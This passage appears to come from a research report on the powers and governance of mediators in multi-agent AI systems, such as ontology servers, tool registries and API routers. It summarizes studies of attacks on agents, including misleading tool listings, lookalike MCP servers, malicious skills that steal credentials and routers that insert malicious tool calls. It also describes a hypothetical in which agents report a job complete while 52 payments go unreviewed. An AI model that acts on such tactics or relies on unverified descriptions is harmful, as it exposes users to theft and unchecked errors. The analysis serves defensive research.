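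AI models may add to the load on central services, and they have not made those services faster. Health Samurai reports that developers are increasingly connecting terminology servers to AI systems to ground the systems' answers. Agents can also send far more queries than people do. Chethan's agent averaged 11 tool calls per question until he limited it to three rounds of calls, which cut the average to four. In a check of 24 questions, the limit did not change the facts in any answer. If every call needed one lookup that took 298 milliseconds, as Ontoserver's did, 11 calls would add 3.3 seconds to an answer and four would add 1.2 seconds. Chethan's software avoids this delay by keeping its definitions in memory.

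An outage may do more harm when the client is a language model. HL7's publishing tool stopped or printed a warning when it could not reach the server. A model might answer from its training instead, and the user could not tell an invented code from one the model had looked up unless the software around the model reported the failure.

Updates also remain slow because they depend on people and institutions. A model can draft a definition of a new drug in seconds, but the vocabulary's maintainers must approve it and publish a release, and each hospital must install that release before its server will accept the drug's code.

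## What a mediator can do to the agents that rely on it

An agent that relies on a vocabulary service also relies on whoever runs it. Even an honest operator has certain powers over the agents, and agents can detect the use of only some of those powers.

| Power | Which mediators have it | Could the agents notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Brokers and translators in the message path read whole messages; matchmakers read requests and advertisements; ontology servers see lookups | No |
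| Log | Any mediator, for whatever it can read | No |
| Refuse | All of them | Yes, unless the refusal looks like an empty result |
| Delay | All of them | They can measure a delay but seldom learn its cause |
| Rewrite | Brokers and translators in the message path | Only by comparing what one agent sent with what the other received |
| Redefine a term for everyone | Ontology servers, and translators through their mappings | Only by comparing the definition with an older copy |
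| Choose which agents others find | Matchmakers, brokers and registries | Only by searching another directory |

The operator of an ontology server can guess what a company is working on from the terms its agent looks up, for example when a carmaker's agent suddenly looks up dozens of terms for solid-state batteries. Refusals can be hard to spot, because a matchmaker that leaves out a rival just returns a shorter list. Delay matters most when timing decides the outcome, as when a broker holds back one bidder's message in an auction.

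There is some evidence from API routers that operators in such positions abuse them. These services forward an agent's requests to language models from several companies. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router has the full text of every prompt, reply and tool call while it handles the request. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 routers, of which 9 inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. Two routers adapted their behaviour to evade detection, so the true numbers may be higher. These routers stand between an agent and its model, but a broker that handles unencrypted messages between two agents has the same opportunities.

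Mediators may soon gain more power over which agents others find. Most models currently select a tool by reading the descriptions of all the available ones, which becomes impractical when there are thousands. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes moving the choice into a dedicated search service that can also consider who published a tool and how people use it. This would probably improve the results, but the model would see only the tools the service returns, instead of every option. The proposal allows for many such services, so an agent that distrusts one could at least compare its results with another's.

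### A definition that narrows overnight

Schoenegger and colleagues describe a communication failure between two agents that interpret "high-risk" differently. A change on an ontology server can cause the same failure even when both agents interpret the term identically.

A bank has a policy agent, which decides what to check, and a screening agent, which checks payments. Both take the meaning of "high-risk" from an outside ontology server, which defines a high-risk payment as one that triggers at least one warning. On a typical day, 60 of the bank's 1,000 payments trigger a warning, and 8 of those trigger a severe one.

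One night, the operator changes the definition of "high-risk" from "at least one warning" to "at least one severe warning". In the morning, the policy agent sends its usual instruction, "flag high-risk cases". The screening agent looks up the term, flags 8 payments instead of 60, and reports that it has flagged all the high-risk cases. To check the report, the policy agent looks up the same term, applies the new definition to the day's payments, finds the same 8 and records the job as complete. The other 52 payments go through without review.

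Neither agent detects an error. The instruction arrived exactly as the policy agent wrote it, so a signature on it would be valid. "High-risk" is still a listed term, so a schema check would pass. The new definition doesn't contradict anything in the ontology, since a payment with a severe warning also has a warning. The certification test that Schoenegger and colleagues propose would also pass, because the two agents agree about every payment. The operator didn't need access to the bank's payments or messages.

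Somebody at the bank might notice that the number of flags had fallen from 60 to 8, or that fraud had risen. An agent that only checks its work against the current definition would not look for these clues, which come from outside the vocabulary. A language model has also learned a meaning of "high-risk" from its training, so it might question the new definition. But developers who adopt a shared vocabulary generally want their agents to follow it.

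The operator may have meant well. Perhaps an insurer that uses the same server complained about false alarms, and the narrower definition suits it better. The bank gets the change the same night because it shares the term with the insurer.

### False listings and misleading descriptions

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns registries of tools and agents, not ontology servers. In most of these studies, the false information comes from someone listed in the registry rather than from its operator. The studies are still relevant because they show how readily agents act on descriptions they cannot check.

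In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) used misleading listings to get agents to call malicious tools 81% to 95% of the time across ten simulated scenarios. The attacks hardly affected the agents' tasks, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, connected each of five newer models to two MCP servers, one genuine and one false, and asked it to fetch a dataset. When the false tool's listing was unrelated to the task, no model chose it. When the listing matched the genuine one in name, description and input format, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose the false tool in all 50 of their trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 84%. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 6% and asked the user in the other 94%. No model picked the genuine tool without asking, even though half the requests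 stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

The 100% rates are odd, because a model choosing at random between two identical listings would pick the false one about half the time. Something else, perhaps the order of the list, must have influenced the choice, so the exact percentages are unreliable as a forecast. The main conclusion still holds that a model cannot identify a tool's provider from text that anyone can copy. Claude's caution helps only if the user has some way to tell the two tools apart.

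Deliberate attacks seem to be much rarer in some real registries than these results might suggest. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid A2A agent cards. Two reviewers classed 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. In the middle of ordinary marketing text, one card stated that its agent should be the top recommendation for questions about cryptocurrency. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers in the official MCP registry and found no overt hidden instructions in their tool descriptions. The scanner looked for known patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions.

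Inaccurate descriptions are more common than malicious ones. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found that 9.93% did not match. Most mismatches concerned what the tool does, and the most common fault was claiming too much. In an illustrative case, a weather tool also stores the user's query and reports it to an analytics service. Developers can cause mismatches innocently by updating the code and forgetting to update the description, but an agent that relies on the description is still misinformed.

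ClawHub is the main exception to the low rate of attacks. It is a public registry of "skills", which are natural-language instructions for an agent called OpenClaw. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that the first security audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) puts the eventual total at 1,184 or more, published from twelve accounts. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their ratings, and the skills stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Publishing required only a week-old account. The difference from the MCP registry may therefore reflect how attractive and how easy a target ClawHub was, and neither rate should be treated as typical.

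Screening has not solved the problem. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills in seven registries, including 262 in three registries that already had security checks. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues asked nine language models to judge 260 synthetic bad agent cards, and individual models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of them. A model that catches more bad cards may also flag more harmless ones. On the real cards, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged every suspicious or malicious card but also 45.7% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.5 flagged 89.3% and 5.0%, respectively. Because harmless cards are far more common, about a third of GPT-5.5's warnings were still false alarms.

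Removing the central registry solves only part of the problem. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that protocols with a central registry were more vulnerable to floods of bogus entries, and that A2A largely avoided this by not having one. But an A2A agent still has to decide whether to trust each card it reads.

The evidence on silent changes is the most relevant to the bank's problem. Kraishan found that 40.6% of 8,900 MCP servers with more than one published version had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, many of which may have been harmless corrections. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an agent that already uses the server can distinguish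 a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no versions of the tool definitions, so it has no record of changes to them.

The attack rates do not carry over to ontology servers, because strangers can add entries to an open registry but usually cannot edit a managed ontology. FIPA's ontology agent, for example, can refuse unauthorized changes. Competing lookalikes are also less of a problem when an agent has already chosen its ontology. But agents still depend on text they cannot verify, and a term's meaning can still change while its name stays the same. These risks may even be worse with an ontology server, because a bad definition affects every agent that uses the term, while a false tool affects only the agents that choose it.

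### The case for a central channel

The same powers can protect agents and the people they serve. A supervisor may have to watch 45 connections if ten agents talk to each other directly, but only one broker if all their messages go through it. A common vocabulary helps too, since a rule such as "no agent may order more than 200 kg of any chemical" is much easier to enforce when every agent uses the same names for chemicals.

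In Ben Khaled and Monticolo's graph-based protocol, each agent signs its messages and has permission for only certain operations, so the software can block a diagnostic agent from altering the graph. The system also logs every operation. An auditor can replay a conversation on the graph and check that each result follows from the request, which explains the protocol's perfect auditability score. Maintenance technicians rated the system's trustworthiness at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for agents that communicated in free text.

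The bank's log must preserve the definition that was in force at each moment, because an auditor who replayed the messages with the current definition would conclude that 8 flags was the right answer. With that log, the auditor could find exactly when the definition changed and list every agent that had looked up the term since. Centralization makes mistakes more damaging but easier to find and correct. If each agent had its own definition in a private prompt, a bad edit would affect only one agent, but the auditor would have to inspect the prompts one by one.

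A central service can also stop a harmful request or withdraw a malicious listing for everyone at once, but to do so it must be able to read them. If agents encrypt their messages to keep a broker from reading them, the broker cannot translate or inspect them either. Owners have to decide whether they are more worried about the mediator or about the other agents. The case for a readable central channel is strong within one company, which already has a right to see the messages. It is much weaker between competitors, especially if one of them runs the channel.

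A mediator governs only what passes through it, so it cannot log or stop messages that agents exchange some other way.

### Testing the safeguards

**Fixed versions.** If the bank's agents had specified version 1 of the ontology, they would have continued to flag 60 payments. Specifying a version is the simplest protection against a sudden change, but an operator could edit the text without changing the version number. An agent can guard against that by storing a hash of the text, as Agora's agents do with their protocol documents. The hash has to cover every definition that the term depends on. Otherwise the operator could leave the definition of "high-risk" unchanged and narrow the definition of "warning", on which it depends.

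Fixing the version of a definition does not help if the definition was bad from the start, and it blocks corrections as well as harmful changes. Agents also have to recheck the definition, but *ETDI* (2025) notes that standard MCP clients typically do not re-examine a tool's full definition after a user approves it.

Behaviour can also change while the text stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) monitored 59 real tools for eleven weeks, and 7 of them began to respond differently although their version numbers had not changed. They recommend recording a trusted tool's answers to a set of test inputs and comparing them with its later answers. In a trial with 16 tasks, this reduced the number that used corrupted data from 15 to 9. The agent's task success rate did not change, so success rates alone would not have revealed the problem. The method also missed two altered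 tools because none of the test inputs triggered the difference.

The bank could test its definitions in the same way, by keeping a few hundred old payments with their correct flags and rerunning them whenever the ontology changed. If the sample included enough payments with only mild warnings, the new definition would fail the test immediately. This seems the most useful check for a narrowed term because it measures the effect of the change instead of the wording.

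A digital signature shows who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since. It would expose an impostor or a dishonest broker that edited the definition on its way to the bank, but not the operator, who would validly sign the narrower definition. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues likewise point out that a validly signed agent card can still be deceptive. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a directory that signs its answers, but also lists a compromised registry among the threats. An attacker who controlled the signing key could sign false answers.

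Signatures can also protect messages that pass through intermediaries, as Yuan and colleagues note, but a translator has to change the message and so invalidates the sender's signature. The translator should therefore forward the signed original with the translation. The receiver may not understand the original, but if a dispute arises, it can show the original to someone who does.

**Translating back.** The sender can have its message translated into the receiver's vocabulary and then back again, and compare the result with what it wrote. Let f be the translation and g the return. The message x passes if

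g(f(x)) = x

This would usually catch a loss like the grapefruit's. It misses any substitution that the return trip reverses. Suppose a dishonest translator applies a swap, s, that exchanges oranges and lemons. Swapping twice restores the original, so

g(s(s(f(x)))) = g(f(x)) = x

The grower receives an order for lemons, but when the order is translated back, the supermarket still sees oranges. Using a different translator to translate it back would expose the swap. The check would also raise false alarms over harmless changes, such as "quicksilver" returning as "mercury". It would not help the bank, because "high-risk" comes back as "high-risk" whatever the term means.

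If two translators each get 5% of messages wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of messages. But they will disagree on at least the 9.5% that exactly one of them gets wrong, and somebody has to resolve those cases. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that three security scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 ClawHub skills that all three had checked. Scanning is a different task from translation, but the result shows how much arbitration a second opinion can create.

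The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent. Two translators that use the same hub will both translate "grapefruit" as "fruit", and two that consult the bank's ontology server will both adopt the narrower "high-risk". Each additional translator can also read the messages, so this safeguard reduces privacy as well as the risk of rewriting.

**Public logs.** If an operator publishes every change to its definitions in a log that it cannot alter, it cannot change a term secretly or deny having done so. (The certification ledger applies the same idea to agents' test answers.) Agents that compare the definitions they receive with the log can also find out whether the operator has given different definitions to different customers. The log should contain definitions but not the agents' messages, which may be confidential.

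A log does not prevent a harmful change, and it helps only if someone reads it. The official MCP registry gives an idea of the workload. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) counted 38.7 description changes a day among about 19,000 entries. Only 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days, but when Bharti simulated rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes, this caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its hash changes and periodically reviewing the whole registry.

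At the bank, an automatic alert about the new definition could have reached the staff before the screening agent started work. They would still have had to judge whether the narrower definition was an improvement, and the log would not have let them reverse the change.

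## Who decides what the terms mean

If the bank's staff want the old definition of "high-risk" back, they have to persuade whoever controls the vocabulary. Their chances depend on who can change a definition, who can object, who pays for upkeep, and whether the bank can leave or run its own copy. The table compares five vocabularies and standards on these points. One company controls Schema.org, groups of companies support MCP and A2A, countries fund SNOMED CT, and anyone can add terms under the Agentic Resource Discovery specification (ARD).

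| | Who can change a definition | How others can object | Can users leave or copy it? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema.org | Google | In public, but Google decides | Yes, but copied terms need new addresses | Mainly Google, through its staff |
| MCP | Core Maintainers, unless a Lead Maintainer vetoes it | By proposing a change | Yes, under an open licence | Member companies |
| A2A | A steering committee | By proposing a change | Yes, under an open licence | Companies, through the staff they assign |
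| SNOMED CT | The non-profit body that owns it | Through their country's national centre | They can add terms or stay on an old release | Member countries |
| ARD | Anyone, in a namespace of their own | Search services can ignore a term | Yes, by using another namespace | Whoever publishes or indexes the entries |

### How one company came to run Schema.org

Schema.org gives website owners standard labels for their content, so that software can read that a page describes an event and when the event starts. More than 45 million web domains used it by 2024. Agents also use it, through ANP and NLWeb.

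Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched Schema.org in June 2011, and the Russian search company Yandex joined that November. According to *How We Work*, the project's undated account of its procedures, anyone could propose a term in public. A webmaster gathered the proposals into a draft release, which went to a steering group. If the group approved the draft and nobody raised a concern within the next 10 business days, the webmaster published it. The group had never released anything without unanimous agreement, so one member could hold up a definition. According to *About Schema.org*, most members came from the four search companies. The group also had a few independent experts and a seat available to W3C, the main standards body for the web.

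The process became faster and looser in May 2023. Brickley (2023), who ran the project's daily operations, announced that improvements would go live as soon as possible and that good changes would quickly follow any bad ones. The project published six releases between 16 and 23 May. Brickley pointed out that conflicts had been rare since 2011. The method suits labels on web pages, where a mistake that lasts a few days does little harm. But if a bank took its definition of "high-risk" from such a vocabulary, a mistake could leave 52 payments a day unreviewed until somebody noticed.

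By 2026 Google was running Schema.org directly, much as it runs the Chromium browser project and Android. *Relationship between CG and Schema.org*, a page from the project's discussion group at W3C, explains that ultimate control comes from the domain name, which Google owns. The discussion group has no control, and W3C does not govern the project. *About Schema.org* still describes the steering group, but the page is probably out of date, since it names Peter Mika as Yahoo's regular participant while also saying that he led Yahoo's involvement only until 2016.

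Public discussion on the schema.org mailing list has nearly stopped. W3C's *public-schemaorg@w3.org Mail Archives* list 540 messages from 2018 and 31 from 2025. Contributors also discuss proposals on GitHub, where the project keeps its files, so the drop in messages exaggerates the decline in public discussion.

A small addition can still go through quickly. Shanks, a web developer in Australia, wrote to the list on 16 April 2026 that Schema.org's medical specialties did not include "Ophthalmic" (Shanks, 2026). He needed it for an eye clinic's website, and the nearest term, "Optometric", was wrong because optometrists cannot perform surgery. A Google engineer suggested he submit the addition himself. Shanks had done so by 25 April, and the engineer approved it two days later for the next release.

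A formal committee would probably have taken longer than 11 days. But this was an easy case, because a longer list of specialties harms nobody. Narrowing an existing term would have affected every site that used it, and if the engineer had approved such a change, the sites' owners would have had nobody outside Google to appeal to.

### Who uses the terms, and what for

In June 2026, Google released the first official figures on the use of Schema.org's vocabulary. *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) presents the release as a step toward transparency. According to PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026), 12 of the 958 types, including "Organization" and "Person", each appeared on more than 10 million domains, but 76.9% of all 5,545 terms appeared on fewer than 1,000 domains.

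Website software inserts many of the popular terms automatically, so their popularity is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. A term can also be rare without having failed, because only a few kinds of organization need to describe, for example, a medical procedure. The figures come only from Google's crawler, although the project has invited other companies to contribute theirs.

Google also influences the vocabulary through its search engine. Website owners generally add a label hoping that Google will use it. Millions of domains labelled their lists of frequently asked questions, largely because Google displayed such lists in search results, and Google later scaled the feature back. Search Engine Journal reports that Google planned to remove some types from Search Console, its reporting tool for website owners, starting in January 2026. Decisions like these can make a term almost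 useless without changing its definition. The W3C discussion group advises people not to campaign for new terms unless some application will use them.

Story Needle's *Time to end Google's domination of schema.org* argued, nearly a decade after Schema.org's launch, that site owners had hoped for more choice between search engines but competition had shrunk instead. It also notes that a Google employee proposed the W3C group and soon became its chair. This doesn't show that Schema.org caused the loss of competition, but the worry about control looks more justified now that the steering group seems to be gone.

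*Terms of service* licenses Schema.org under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy the vocabulary and adapt it outside the project if they share the result on the same terms. The project has never explained how this condition applies to mappings or to a company's internal data, which might deter companies from building their own ontologies on Schema.org.

Controlling a copy of the vocabulary is hard in practice because every term's identifier is a web address under schema.org. Whoever made the copy would have to give the terms new addresses, and search engines and agents would not recognize those until somebody mapped them to the originals.

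Extending the vocabulary is easier than replacing it. GS1, the organization behind product barcodes, publishes its own vocabulary for use alongside Schema.org's and doesn't need Schema.org's approval. In March 2026, Schema.org's maintainers added statements identifying equivalent terms in the two vocabularies. A company with unusual products can therefore define its own terms and still use the common ones for names and prices.

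### Companies that share control

MCP began at Anthropic. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation to take over MCP and two other projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

Companies pay for influence over the new Agentic AI Foundation. Platinum membership costs $350,000 and includes a guaranteed seat on the governing board, and all eight places are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate candidates for a shared seat. Approved universities, public bodies and non-profits can join free but have no vote. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced new members in February, including 18 Gold members. At list prices, those 18 pay $3.6 million in total, more than the $2.8 million paid by the eight Platinum members.

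This money does not buy a vote on MCP's text. The board handles strategic investment, and mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* reports that the project kept its own hierarchy when it moved. Engineers from several companies take part in decisions, but a very small group has the final say. Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, which can come from outsiders. Model Context Protocol lets Lead Maintainers veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers, and asks them to explain their reasoning in public. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that the project added a second leader, Den Delimarsky, and a Core Maintainer from Amazon Web Services in April 2026.

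A2A spreads the power more widely. Google launched it in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, which promised long-term neutrality. A technical steering committee makes the decisions. Under the project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, companies each appoint one employee as a voting member and can replace that person. The committee intends its meetings to be public.

These company appointments were supposed to be temporary. The committee has to choose a permanent way of filling its seats, such as an election. The new method will take effect 18 months after the project began, around December 2026, unless the committee picks another date, and it could change the balance of power.

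A2A also lets developers try out an experimental extension and then ask the committee to make it official. The A2A project's *Extension and Binding Governance* requires evidence of demand, maintainers for the extension, and a vote. At least half the committee must attend, and a majority of those present must approve, so three votes could be enough on a committee of eight. An industry that wanted one meaning for "delivered" could define it in an extension.

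Neither project currently does much about such words. The Agentic AI Foundation has seven working groups, but none is named for vocabulary or meaning.

The medical vocabulary SNOMED CT is under more public control. Member countries fund the non-profit organization that owns it, and national centres pass on requests for changes. A hospital that disagrees with a new definition can keep using an older release for a while. One drawback is that updates are slow. Shanks got his medical specialty approved in less than two weeks, but nobody was going to use it to choose a treatment.

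### Letting anyone add terms

ARD does not require everyone to agree on one vocabulary. Version 0.91, a proposal dated 26 August 2026, covers how publishers describe tools and agents so that search services can find them. R.V. Guha, who co-founded Schema.org, wrote it with two co-authors who work at Google and Hugging Face.

Each description uses terms from a default namespace, a named set of terms. A publisher can also declare other namespaces and use their terms without asking anyone to change the specification. If two trade bodies define "delivered" differently, each can put its definition in its own namespace, and software can tell the two apart, as the Ontolingua Server could with its two meanings of "test".

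This freedom does not guarantee that a new term will have any effect. Under the *ARD Specification*, a search service indexes the terms it recognizes and preserves the rest. If the largest service did not recognize a growers' association's term for organic fruit, the growers' entries would still contain the term, but buyers could not search by it there. The specification does not settle which extra namespaces services will recognize, but it predicts that the number will grow. In practice, the operators of popular search services would decide which definitions matter, as Google does for labels on web pages.

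ARD has two features that limit this power. It supports federation, in which separate search services can refer requests to each other, so a buyer doesn't have to depend on one operator. It also has rules to verify that an entry comes from the publisher it names. Verification can prove that a growers' association published the entry, but a buyer whose agent defines "organic" differently could still order the wrong fruit.

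### When a definition settles a dispute

Some words are useful because nobody has defined them exactly. Suppose a fishing association, a supermarket and a conservation charity jointly promote "sustainable" fish. The association means that fish stocks are not shrinking. The supermarket is mostly concerned with transport emissions, and the charity with harm to other species. They can work together for years without resolving this difference. But when the supermarket's purchasing agent needs a definition, whoever writes it has to choose among these meanings, and may decide against two of the partners on a question they had all avoided.

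A shared term can resemble what sociologists call a boundary object, which is loose enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for the groups to cooperate around it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "coalition fracture" for what happens when someone fixes a single meaning for a word whose openness had made cooperation possible. In one of its examples, software that plans how to make a chemical has to use one definition of "similarity", which could displace the working definitions that chemists use in different settings.

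Coalition fracture is one possible result of what some researchers call ambiguity collapse, in which a language model picks one of a term's several legitimate interpretations and bypasses the discussion people would normally use to settle on one. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library books under a law against depictions of "sex acts", instead of reviewing each book by hand. The argument does not apply when one meaning is clearly correct, as when a model reads "quicksilver" as mercury.

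People also fix the meanings of vague words, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when models do it. Models are cheap and always available, so the same interpretation can spread very widely. Users often treat a model's reply as the final answer, whereas they might argue with a coworker. Courts and committees usually give reasons and allow appeals, while models generally do not. The paper is conceptual and collects examples, some of them hypothetical, but does not measure how often the harm occurs.

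The third difference is a point in favour of ontologies. An ontology also fixes one reading, but people can see the definition, find out who wrote it and ask for a change. If the supermarket's agent used natural language alone, its model would still have to determine which fish were sustainable, and the charity might never learn how. But an entry in a shared ontology fixes the answer for every agent that uses it, whereas a model's interpretation may vary between conversations. The argument is therefore more a reason to care about who can edit the entry than a reason to avoid writing one.

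The usual reply is that agents have to act on some interpretation of a term anyway. The purchasing agent must either buy a shipment or reject it, and it cannot decide using a definition that three organizations have agreed to leave open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and object only when the choice causes one of the harms they describe.

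This reply is right about individual actions, but agents need not all use the same reading. The supermarket can buy fish by its own definition of "sustainable" while the charity's agent rates the same fish by another. They need a common definition only for joint decisions, such as whether a shipment meets a contract, and they can write it into that contract without imposing it on the whole trade. The shared vocabulary could have separate terms for "stable stocks" and "low transport emissions" and leave "sustainable" undefined. Agents could then exchange the facts and refer the disputed judgement to people.

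Schema.org's maintainers similarly make no property compulsory and do not try to agree on what an ideal description of a person or place should contain. *How We Work* says this makes consensus much easier. Some definitions are also very broad. For example, "startDate" means the start date and time of "the item" because it has to fit everything the vocabulary applies it to. But two agents can both use a broad term correctly and still misunderstand each other.

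### What public rules cover

Most proposals for agent registries, such as the Agent Name Service, deal with identity and security but not with what terms mean. ANP is a partial exception because its agents negotiate their protocols. However, they start partly from Schema.org's terms, so they depend on definitions that Google controls.

PPC Land reports that in April 2026 the European Commission adopted preliminary findings that would require Google to share search data with rival search engines on fair terms. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. Sharing the data could help a rival improve its results, but it would leave Google in charge of Schema.org. A rule aimed at vocabularies might instead require operators to give notice before they change a definition, and to keep the old version available for users who object.

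Public bodies already define many terms for particular industries, although not specifically for agents. Schema.org's maintainers have drawn on some of these definitions, which can therefore reach agents without any government running an ontology server. In 2025 the maintainers updated their terms for legislation to match the European Legislation Identifier, a common scheme for describing laws. In March 2026 they added examples for the EU's digital product passports, which are electronic product records, and aligned them with codes from the United Nations body for trade standards.

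Relying on a legal definition works best where the law already needs a precise term. If a financial regulator defined a "high-risk payment", the bank, its insurer and the operator of the ontology server could all refer to the same text. The operator could still publish a mistaken or narrower definition, but the bank could compare it with the regulator's text and would have grounds to demand a correction.
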